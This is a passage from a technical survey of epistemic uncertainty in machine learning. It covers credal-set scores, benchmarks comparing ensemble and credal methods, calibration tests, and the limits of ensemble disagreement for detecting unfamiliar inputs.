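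Measuring each set in its own dimension does not help, because a smaller set can then get a higher score. A triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.025, but its base alone has a length of 0.5. Sale and colleagues also prove that as the number of classes grows, most of a set's volume lies close to its boundary. Shrinking a set by 5% in every direction removes about 10% of its volume with three classes and 99.4% with a hundred. The boundary of a credal set is partly arbitrary, so the score would be too. Sale and colleagues propose no substitute and question whether geometry is the right approach.

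González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, keep the geometry but use distances instead of volume. They define three quantities, for which the designer chooses a distance between distributions:

- Total uncertainty is the distance from the set's worst distribution to the nearest corner of the simplex, where one class has all the probability.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is a range, because each distribution in the set has its own distance to its nearest corner.
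- Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set.

With total variation as the distance, input B has a total uncertainty of 0.9, an aleatoric range of 0.1 to 0.5 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.4. Input C has a total uncertainty of 0.5, the same aleatoric range and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.2. The parts aren't meant to add up to the total. Reporting a range addresses the objection about the untossed coin, because the coin's aleatoric uncertainty would be anything from 0 to the maximum. For two classes, the framework gives the scores of Hüllermeier and colleagues.

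Under total variation distance, the epistemic score is half of an existing measure, maximum mean imprecision, so the two rank inputs in the same order. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap in the probability they give to any event. The largest distance within a set is therefore also the largest gap between an upper and a lower probability, which is maximum mean imprecision. González-García and colleagues object to maximum mean imprecision because different credal sets can share the same lower and upper probabilities. The same objection applies to their own score under total variation: the hull and the interval set of the three networks both get 0.25, although one has almost twice the area of the other. Their score is faster to compute, though. For a hull of five predictions, it needs only the ten distances between pairs of members, even with a thousand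 classes.

### The same predictions, scored both ways

These arguments do not establish which score works best in practice. Most earlier experiments could not either, because they compared credal sets from one kind of network with distributions from another. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang and colleagues, February 2026) avoids this problem by building both representations from the same members, so accuracy is identical and only the way their predictions are summarized differs.

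Wang and colleagues compared the scores on six families of model: variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, Masksembles and packed ensembles. The groups had between four and ten members, and every model was trained ten times. The 14 benchmarks were six tests of selective prediction and eight of out-of-distribution detection, on small photographs and pictures of clothing, house numbers, ships and slides of lymph node tissue. For each benchmark and family, they tested whether each pair of scores differed by a statistically significant amount over the ten runs, then subtracted each score's losses from its wins.

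The table gives averages over the six families. The first three columns are AUROC values for detecting unfamiliar images. The models were trained on CIFAR-10 for the first two columns and on ships for the third. The last column is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of rejected images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against clothing | Ships against corrupted ships | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 |
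|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.9807 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.9815 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.9823 |
| Entropy difference | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 | 0.9764 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.9822 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.9819 |

Neither representation did best on every test. The generalised Hartley measure, which needs a credal set, had the most net wins on seven of the eight detection tests. The exception was a model trained on clothing and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, where entropy difference scored 0.931 and the generalised Hartley measure 0.917. The Wasserstein distance, which needs a distribution, had the most net wins on all six selective prediction tests, and entropy difference came last on each.

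The choice of score mattered more than the choice of representation. On house numbers, the best credal score had an AUROC 0.013 higher than the best distribution-based score, but scores within each representation differed by about 0.05. With deep ensembles, replacing mutual information with the generalised Hartley measure raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.845. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network, reached 0.807 with the Hartley measure, beating a deep ensemble scored by mutual information. A study that compares two methods with a single score may therefore be measuring how well that score suits each method. On the ships, the model family mattered more. The Hartley measure's AUROC for corrupted ships ranged from 0.730 with variational inference to 0.908 with packed ensembles.

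The scores differ too little in selective prediction to matter to most users. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein distance led the generalised Hartley measure by 0.0001, and the best and worst scores were 0.006 apart. Such a small lead can still be statistically significant if it recurs in nearly every run. Wang and colleagues say the differences are small because the scores often reject much the same images and the models were already accurate before rejecting any. The scores differ more in detection, although researchers dispute whether it is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty.

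Wang and colleagues attribute the Hartley measure's lead to its use of the whole structure of the set. An example makes this plausible, at least in comparison with maximum mean imprecision. Suppose that three of five networks are certain that a picture shows a cat and the other two are certain that it shows a dog. On a second picture, each network is certain of a different class. Maximum mean imprecision is 1 for both pictures, because a single event whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1 is enough to bring it to its maximum. The generalised Hartley measure is 1 for the first picture and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ for the second.

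That sensitivity requires a sum over every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 100 have $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. The Hartley measure, the best detection score in the study, is therefore impossible to compute directly for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. None of the study's benchmarks had more than ten classes, and the tissue slides had two, where the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision are identical. Researchers developed maximum mean imprecision partly to avoid the sum over subsets, and it has an upper bound that can be computed in time proportional to the number of classes. But on all eight detection tests, its average AUROC was lower than those of the Hartley measure and the Wasserstein distance.

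## How estimates of epistemic uncertainty are tested

The comparisons so far measured how well epistemic scores detect unfamiliar pictures or help a model abstain. Researchers rely on such tasks because nobody can observe epistemic uncertainty itself. The label on a test photograph lets an evaluator check whether a prediction was right, but it doesn't give the true class probabilities or how unsure a good learner should be after seeing the training set. In Young's hidden-bit problem, the correct value is known to be 1 bit only because Young specified the process that generates the data.

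When testing on real data, evaluators choose a task that a good epistemic score should help with. *probly*, a software package by Hofman and colleagues, includes a benchmark of 23 methods on three such tasks. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network with each method and averaged the results of three runs.

### Rejecting mistakes and spotting strangers

For selective prediction, the benchmark rejects images in order of total uncertainty, highest first, and reports the area under the curve of accuracy on the remaining images. For a classifier that is right on 80% of images, rejecting at random gives an area of 0.80 and rejecting every mistake first gives 0.98. In this task, a model should reject any image it is likely to misclassify, so a network with excellent probabilities but no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty could do very well. A more accurate model also gets a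 larger area, even if it ranks its mistakes no better.

Out-of-distribution detection uses the epistemic score alone. The benchmark mixes equal numbers of ImageNet pictures and pictures from elsewhere and computes the AUROC of the score for telling them apart. The "near" collections show classes that resemble ImageNet's but are not among them, while the "far" ones contain close-ups of textures and photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist. The test relies on the assumption that a network has more epistemic uncertainty about pictures from a new source. This is usually plausible, but the labels record where a picture came from, not how uncertain the network is about it. The labels can also be wrong. All 5,879 images in NINCO, one of the near collections, were inspected by hand because earlier collections had turned out to contain ImageNet objects.

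| Method (ImageNet) | Selective prediction | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Decalibration | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |
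| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The deep ensemble was the best method at selective prediction, but it beat the single network by only 0.008. On distant images, the ensemble and the better credal methods led by 0.04 to 0.05. On near ones, the ensemble's lead almost disappeared, while the credal methods kept about half of theirs. The evidential networks, which output a Dirichlet distribution in one pass, were among the worst at everything, as expected from the proof by Bengs and colleagues.

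The result for temperature scaling is hard to reconcile with using detection as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method uses one network and has no second-order representation, yet it closed more than half of the gap between the single network and the ensemble on distant images. On CIFAR-10, a method can also do well on one task and fail on the other. Sub-ensembles, whose members share most of their layers, scored 0.994 in selective prediction, slightly above the single network's 0.993, but their AUROC on distant images was 0.498, about the same as random guessing.

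Detection also depends on the formula that turns the members' predictions into a score, as the February 2026 comparison of credal and distribution-based scores found. Hofman and colleagues replaced mutual information with a version of it based on zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right. The deep ensemble's AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 0.901 to 0.799, because the new score is zero whenever all members favour the same class. The change usually made little difference in selective prediction.

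### Choosing what to label

Active learning is the test closest to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data can remove. A model starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. Each round adds labels for the pool inputs with the highest epistemic scores and retrains the model from scratch. Under that definition, a good score should select the inputs whose labels improve the model most.

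The benchmark used CIFAR-10 and two tabular data sets, one of handwritten capital letters and one synthetic. On CIFAR-10, the learner began with 1,000 labels and acquired 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The accuracies below are averaged over the rounds. Margin sampling, the standard baseline, picks inputs where a single network gives its top two classes nearly equal probabilities.

| Method and rule for choosing labels | Letters | Synthetic | CIFAR-10 |
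|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Credal wrapper, epistemic | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Credal wrapper, total | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

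Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty almost everywhere, and usually much better on the synthetic data. On that data, every Bayesian, evidential, ensemble and credal method did worse than a single network trained on examples chosen at random for labelling. The ensembles did best on CIFAR-10, but mostly because they predict better. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched the single network with margin sampling.

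Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a label is useful, and that the fault may lie with the estimates rather than the principle. The task may also contribute, because it is scored by accuracy on typical inputs, whereas mutual information measures how much a label would reveal about the weights. An odd input can reveal a lot about weights that typical inputs hardly use. The learner also chooses each batch all at once, so a thousand similar inputs may each look informative even though the first few labels would make the rest redundant.

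Hofman and colleagues do not name a best method overall because the three tasks favor different properties. They recommend deep ensembles for anyone who needs one method for all three.

### Many labels for one image

Coverage is a more direct test, for data where many people have labelled the same item. The earlier coverage figures for CIFAR-10 use human labels from CIFAR-10H, which has 511,400 labels from 2,571 online workers. If 46 of 51 workers call a picture a cat and five call it a dog, the credal set has to contain the distribution with about 0.90 on cat and 0.10 on dog. For an interval set, each class's share of the votes has to fall within its interval. For a convex hull, a linear program checks whether some weighted average of the members' predictions matches the vote shares.

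Hofman and colleagues allow an error of 0.005 in both checks. Without some tolerance, no set of softmax predictions would contain the votes when all 51 workers agree, because nine classes then have a share of zero and a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

The extreme case of trading width for coverage is a relative-likelihood threshold of zero, where the set contains every distribution. Hofman and colleagues used this case in their decalibration experiments to verify that the method could produce sufficiently varied sets. The *probly* benchmark gives less extreme examples from three further data sets, with ten networks per method:

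| Data | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of MRI scans | Relative likelihood | 83% | 0.67 |
| Quality of MRI scans | Credal wrapper | 23% | 0.13 |
| Fibres in mouse bone | Relative likelihood | 5% | 0.16 |
| Fibres in mouse bone | Credal wrapper | 3% | 0.14 |
| Synthetic coloured shapes | Relative likelihood | 8% | 0.09 |
| Synthetic coloured shapes | Credal wrapper | 30% | 0.12 |

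The MRI task has two classes, so an interval of width 0.67 covers two thirds of the possible probabilities. On the mouse-bone images, both methods fail to cover the votes nearly every time.

In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) tested credal sets by checking how often label sets built from them included the correct label. From each credal set they built the smallest label set that has at least 90% probability under every distribution in the credal set, including some labels only with a certain probability so that the total could be exactly 90%. If the credal set contains the true distribution, the label set must include the correct label at least 90% of the time for that input. When the credal sets were convex hulls of ordinary ensembles, the label sets reached this level for 52% of CIFAR-10 images, 61% of items in a language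 task and 33% of MRI scans. Averaged over all CIFAR-10 images, they still included the correct label 90% of the time, so the usual check on averages would not have revealed the problem.

They also built credal sets to reach a chosen coverage. On held-out images with many votes, they measured the total variation distance between the network's prediction and the votes, and found the radius that contained 90% of the distances. The credal set for a new image contains every distribution within that radius of the network's prediction. Coverage on CIFAR-10 was 90%, as intended, but the credal sets were so large that the resulting label sets contained 6.55 of the ten classes on average. At 80% coverage, the average fell to 1.72.

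Because the radius is the same for every image, these sets can have perfect coverage without being any wider for unusual images than for ordinary ones. Evaluating them therefore also requires a test of whether they are wider where epistemic uncertainty is higher.

### Are the votes the truth?

Löhr and colleagues say that data like these give access to the ground-truth distributions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) is more cautious and treats the votes as approximations of them. There are three separate reasons for this caution.

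One problem is sampling error. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is exactly 0.9 and a credal set puts it between 0.88 and 0.92. With 51 voters, the share of cat votes falls inside that interval only about a third of the time. The credal wrapper's intervals on CIFAR-10 had the same average width, 0.04, so sampling error may explain part of its low coverage. A test like this penalises narrow sets even when they contain the true probability, and only more votes per image would fix this.

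The voters may also differ from the people who made the training labels. A network trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels learns how those labellers behaved. If the online workers who voted were more careless, or better at telling deer from horses, their votes come from a different distribution, and even a perfect estimate of the original labellers' distribution would fail a test against the votes.

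Finally, annotators disagree for different reasons. Some vote "dog" because they can see that the picture is ambiguous, and others because they don't know what they are looking at. Hofman and colleagues deliberately set this difference aside. They take the learner's point of view, from which annotation is part of the process that generates the data. This is consistent, but it counts an annotator's ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty for the network, even though better annotators could remove it.

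### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one label per input. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the members' average prediction. Epistemic calibration instead groups them by the full set of members' predictions and requires the frequency of class 1 in each group to match the average prediction.

In the earlier table of five networks, the average prediction for class 1 is 0.5 on both input A and input B, but the networks agree on A and range from 0.1 to 0.9 on B. Suppose inputs like A and inputs like B are equally common, and class 1 is correct for 30% of inputs like A and 70% of inputs like B. The average prediction is then perfectly calibrated over the two groups combined, but it is off by 0.2 in each group.

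Hoarau restates the condition in terms of spread. Let $r$ be the frequency of class 1 in a group, $h_m$ the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar{h}$ the average. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (r - h_m)^2 = (r - \bar{h})^2 + \text{Var}(h_m).$$

The model is epistemically calibrated if the left side, the members' squared distance from the observed frequency, equals their variance. For B, the squared distance is 0.168 and the variance is 0.128. Hoarau's measure, the expected epistemic calibration error, averages the gaps between these two quantities over groups.

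In an epistemically calibrated model, therefore, the spread of the predictions gives no information about the label beyond what their average gives. Someone who wants to reject likely mistakes could then ignore disagreement, which is consistent with the single network's strong results in selective prediction.

The criterion is weaker than its name suggests, though. The gap between the two sides is $(r - \bar{h})^2$, which doesn't contain the spread. Five identical copies of a calibrated network therefore pass with a spread of zero. A calibrated ensemble still passes if every member's distance from the average doubles, as long as the results are still probabilities. The predictor that cannot distinguish two oppositely biased coins passes too. Hoarau acknowledges that the definition averages over inputs with the same prediction instead of using each input's true probability. The test can show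 that disagreement carries information missing from the average, but not whether the amount of disagreement is right.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks of one class against the rest, dropout and deep ensembles had errors of about 0.01 or less, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had about 0.04. Some of the forest's error may come from Hoarau's estimator. Groups of inputs with exactly equal predictions are too small to use, so the estimator clusters inputs with similar predictions and averages each member's predictions within a cluster before measuring distances. If two members give 0.8 and 0.2 for one input and 0.2 and 0.8 for another in the same cluster, both average 0.5, which removes their spread from only one side of the comparison. With a hundred trees and a hundred clusters, that could happen often. Hoarau notes that the number of possible groups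 grows exponentially with the number of members.

### Whether the two kinds come apart

If the standard decomposition works, its aleatoric and epistemic terms should respond to different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) tested this on twelve methods that produce second-order distributions, including dropout, deep ensembles and Laplace approximations. They computed the rank correlation between the two terms over ImageNet images, where 1 means that both terms put the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The two terms therefore rank images in nearly the same order, which fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that ensemble members disagree more where each of them is less certain.

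Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous pictures are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a network has both noisier labels and less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part of the correlation at no more than 0.45, by correlating the models' epistemic scores with the entropy of human labels. That estimate is probably too low, because human labels are a noisy measure of ambiguity and noise weakens a correlation, but the error would have to be very large to explain a correlation of 0.9.

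They did find two scores that were only weakly correlated. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training classes, and its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary single network was only 0.15. It was unrelated to human disagreement and was the best at detecting corrupted ImageNet pictures. But the method, as designed, includes a training step on unfamiliar examples, and here those were corruptions of the same severity as in the test. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The low correlation makes the score promising to combine with an aleatoric one, but it doesn't establish that the score measures ignorance in general.

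No method stood out at estimating aleatoric uncertainty. Nearly all the scores had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of human labels.

The results for single methods don't always transfer from one benchmark to another. In the tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential networks were considerably better than the rest at giving their mistakes higher uncertainty than their correct predictions, but in *probly* they did badly at selective prediction. Much of this difference comes from the metrics. An AUROC for mistakes doesn't depend on how many mistakes there are, and when Mucsányi and colleagues used a measure that also rewards accuracy, the evidential networks lost their lead. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which Hofman and colleagues recommend to users who can train only one network, was the worst of all at detecting corrupted ImageNet pictures, with an AUROC of 0.675.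 In *probly* it beat the single network on images very unlike the training data but was far behind it on more similar ones, at 0.681 against 0.777.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tried up to fourteen ways of computing an uncertainty score from each method's output. The disagreement terms that theory recommends for epistemic uncertainty were often not the best at detecting corrupted images. Shallow ensembles, whose members share one network except for the output layers, were the best of the second-order methods at this task with their best score, but no better than a single network with the decomposition's epistemic term.

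## Whether disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs

On ImageNet, the disagreement within a deep ensemble detected unfamiliar pictures much better than guessing, but not well enough for a system to rely on. The usual reason for expecting disagreement to work is a short argument:

1. Training makes the members agree on inputs like those in the training set.
2. Training does nothing to make them agree on other inputs.
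3. The members therefore disagree on other inputs.
4. So disagreement marks an input as unfamiliar, and agreement marks it as familiar.

A system that treats disagreement among ensemble members as a sign of an unfamiliar input can raise an alarm when they disagree, or rely on the prediction when they agree. It will raise false alarms when the members disagree on familiar inputs, and wrongly rely on predictions when they agree on unfamiliar ones. The second error is harder to notice because nothing prompts anyone to check.

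The hardest case is a new kind of object that every member confidently gives the same wrong label. Suppose five networks have learned to sort photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks, and all five make the same prediction for a photograph of a dog, with a probability of 0.95 for cat. Every epistemic score is zero, the credal set is a single point, and the entropy of the average prediction is low. No other formula applied to these outputs would help, because the networks might output the same numbers for a real cat.

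*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures such cases with the average wrong agreement, the share of comparisons between two members in which both choose the same wrong class. In its worked example, five models classify three inputs, which gives 30 comparisons. Both members are wrong in 19 of them and agree in 12 of those, so their disagreement would have revealed only the other 7. The measure requires the true labels, so an evaluator can compute it but a deployed system can't.

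### What the members share

The argument assumes that members will differ wherever nothing makes them agree. D'Angelo and Henning's counterexample, in which the data determine which of two functions is right, shows that this assumption can fail. The members of a deep ensemble also share a training set, an architecture and a training procedure. If fur and pointed ears are enough to tell cats from vehicles, all five networks in an ensemble may well learn to rely on them, and all five will then classify a dog as a cat.

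A shared architecture can strongly limit disagreement among graph neural networks. These make predictions about networks of linked items, such as roads or molecules, and each layer updates an item's features using those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five on eight data sets. In earlier work on images, an ensemble typically gave the correct answer about 20% more probability than a single network did. The gain was below 1% on the graph classification tasks and usually about 5% on the regression tasks, where the largest gain was 14%.

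The ensemble did worst at predicting traffic speeds on a road network from measurements at some points. Vieira and colleagues compared it with a trivial model that fits one bell curve to the training speeds and predicts that curve for every location.

| Method | Log loss | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial model | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
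| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the trivial model but had a much worse log loss, because it was far too confident. The Gaussian process became less certain away from the measured locations, as one would hope, but the ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere except for occasional spikes at locations where it had training data.

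For two other data sets, Vieira and colleagues tested the ensembles on deliberately shifted data. Errors grew, but the ensembles still improved likelihood over a single network by less than 3%. The members computed nearly the same function but had not converged to the same weights, since a network with their averaged weights generally did worse than a single member.

Part of the explanation is that graph networks tend to give linked nodes similar predictions. Let the energy of a set of predictions be the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two linked predictions. If every member reproduces the training labels exactly and the members' average energy is at most $\rho$, then

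$$\text{total variance over all nodes} \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that match the training labels, and $\lambda$ measures how tightly the graph ties unlabelled nodes to labelled ones. Take one unlabelled node between two nodes labelled 0. A prediction of $f$ has energy $2f^2$, so $E_{\min}$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 2. With $\rho = 0.02$, the members' variance at that node can't exceed 0.01. With nine unlabelled nodes in a row, $\lambda$ falls to 0.098 and the limit on the members' total variance across those nodes rises to about 0.2.

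This bound depends on the smoothing that graph networks do, so it doesn't apply to image classifiers. When Vieira and colleagues trained ordinary networks, which ignore the links, on a chain of 100 nodes, the members disagreed freely on the nodes between the labelled ones. The bound also doesn't explain why the Bayesian version did better on the roads, since it doesn't account for training. It shows that members can agree because of their architecture, even where they have no evidence.

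### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement also depends on the size of the members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers ensembles in which each member is the average of a group of networks. These members disagree less as the groups grow, because every average approaches the same value. If individual networks' probabilities for some input have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 12 networks have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

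Kirsch divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information on pictures of house numbers fell towards zero, and the AUROC for detecting those pictures slowly declined. Some of the decline may have come from having fewer groups, because two group averages give a noisier estimate of disagreement than 24 single networks do.

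Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles. In his test, ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks got wider, on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits still improved slightly. An AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so disagreement can shrink on all of them without lowering it. Smaller disagreement would hurt a system that raises an alarm when disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, because a threshold chosen for narrow networks would be too high for wide ones. Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection did get significantly worse with width for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

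His partial remedy is to extract an ensemble from one wide network:

1. Train a single wide network.
2. Learn ten masks, each of which keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix. Choose them so that each masked network still fits the training digits and the masks differ as much as possible.
3. Treat the ten masked networks as members.

These members had nearly the same mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width, and extracting them took far less computation. However, the networks in this comparison were wide, and their disagreement had already shrunk. The entropy of the extracted ensemble's average prediction was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy.

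For large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch skipped the step that averages over regions of the image and treated the regions' separate predictions as members of an ensemble. When the model could reject the images on which these members disagreed most, the largest extracted ensembles had better accuracy and log loss than the single network but worse calibration. He calls the results "mixed but promising". The test images were new photographs of familiar classes, so the results are not evidence about unfamiliar objects.

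Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for a simplified network whose hidden units have fixed random weights and whose last layer is the only part trained. The network has more units than training examples, so every ensemble member reproduces the training labels exactly. In this setting, the average of infinitely many members is the same function as one member with infinitely many units. The members' variance at an input is therefore the average squared gap between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. This variance measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger. The result is consistent with the close match that Abe and colleagues found between ensembles and single larger networks.

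Whether this variance also tracks unfamiliarity depends on the random units. If their outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, then with $N$ training examples and $D$ units

$$\text{ensemble variance} = \text{Gaussian process variance} \times \frac{c}{D - N - 1},$$

where $c$ is the same for every input. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian process would. The size of the variance still depends on the width. With six examples, going from 200 units to 2,000 divides it by about ten, although the data are the same.

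With ReLU units, $c$ is no longer constant. The ensemble variance is still zero at the training points, but elsewhere it can rank inputs differently from the Gaussian process variance. In a test with six examples and 200 units, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed greatly. They conclude that ensemble variance has no general interpretation as uncertainty. Their proofs cover only regression with hidden units that are not trained, so for real networks the conclusion rests more on experiments like those of Abe and colleagues.

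### Young's two theorems

In the hidden-bit problem, a drug's effect in children is unknown and all the data come from adults. The problem's correct epistemic term is known, so it can be compared with an ensemble's disagreement. Young used the version with 10% label noise, where the correct value is 0.53 bits (0.368 nats).

The first theorem concerns predictors trained on many simulated versions of a problem, as some recent models are, rather than on one data set. Such a predictor sees the outcome for children in training, but the drug works in half of the versions and fails in the other half. Log loss is lowest when the predictor gives a probability of one half, so with enough training all ensemble members predict that and stop disagreeing. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the mutual information was 0.231 after very little training and 0.00035 at the end, while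 the correct value was 0.368 throughout. An ensemble of true posterior samples would have kept the correct value, because half of its members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1.

In this case the ensemble's averaged prediction is still uncertain, because a prediction of one half has the highest possible entropy. But all of this uncertainty is wrongly counted as aleatoric, which would mislead someone deciding whether to accept the outcome as random or test the drug in children. In the dog example, the averaged prediction is confident, so its entropy doesn't reveal the uncertainty.

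An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one data set and never sees the outcomes for children, so nothing pulls its members towards one half. Young therefore considers a second theorem closer to standard practice. It covers a linear model with more weights than training examples, noiseless labels, and training that starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$ and continues until the model fits the data exactly. Training changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so each member keeps its random starting values in every other direction. If $x_\perp$ is the part of an input $x$ that lies outside the directions in the training data, the members' variance at $x$ is

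$$\alpha^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2.$$

For example, if a model has two weights and a single training input, (1, 0), training fixes the first weight and leaves the second at its random initial value. The ensemble members agree on (2, 0), but their predictions on (0, 1) have a variance of $\alpha^2$, which is 0.01 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1 if $\alpha = 1$. With 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, Young's measurements matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

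If a person's prior for each weight has standard deviation $\tau$, the correct epistemic variance is $\tau^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$. The ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which depends on the scale an engineer chooses for the starting weights. Young presents this as a failure, and it is one for anyone who needs the size of the uncertainty. But the factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly, and the theorem supports using disagreement to identify unfamiliar inputs. Randomised priors deliberately use the same mechanism, choosing the random starting point to match the prior.

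The theorem's result depends on how the models are initialised and trained. A penalty on large weights pulls the unconstrained weights towards zero, and after enough training the disagreement disappears. Dern and colleagues' models start with their trained weights at zero, so they have no such random remainder, and their variance shrinks as they get wider. Real ensembles use learned features, weight penalties and limited training. Young expects their behaviour to fall somewhere between the two theorems, which gives no reason to expect their disagreement to have the right size.

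### Where disagreement works

Despite these results, disagreement is often useful. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested it on networks that predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface in place of a slow simulation. They trained five networks on 3,252 fastback cars. The ensemble's spread was generally larger at points on the surface where its prediction was further from the simulated value, so an engineer could use the spread to judge which parts of a prediction to distrust. The same was true of the uncertainty estimates from dropout and from a Gaussian process built on the network's features.

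In reinforcement learning, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes the variance across several predictors as one of its detectors. Predictors trained on the same experience often disagree more in situations that the experience hardly covers, or after the environment's behaviour has changed. The paper nevertheless advises treating this variance as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete measure of abnormality.

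Disagreement works especially well for estimating the error rate on a whole data set. Suppose 80% of training runs call a certain kind of picture a cat and 20% call it a dog, and 80% of such pictures really are cats. One run is wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and two runs disagree with the same probability. If an ensemble is calibrated, meaning that its vote shares match the true frequencies in this way, the rate of disagreement on unlabelled data estimates the error rate. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting performance on shifted data, reports that agreement did well even where this assumption failed. Its rank correlation with actual performance was 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images on which calibration was much worse.

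In all these cases, the model can give a correct output. A point on a car has a true pressure, and "cat" is the correct label for a cartoon of a cat. Disagreement then measures how hard the input is for this kind of model, and harder inputs are more often unfamiliar. But a network trained to recognize only airplanes, cats and trucks has no correct output for a dog.

### Doubt about a label and doubt about origin

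Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it concerns which of the classifier's labels fits an input, not whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about an input from the training distribution and confident about one from outside it.

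A network can be uncertain about a familiar input because more than one label fits it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images. When Li and colleagues tested whether standard uncertainty scores could distinguish such photographs from pictures of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. In a collection of close-up textures, the scores detected the striped ones as unfamiliar no better than chance. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, an average of more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures were also accepted.

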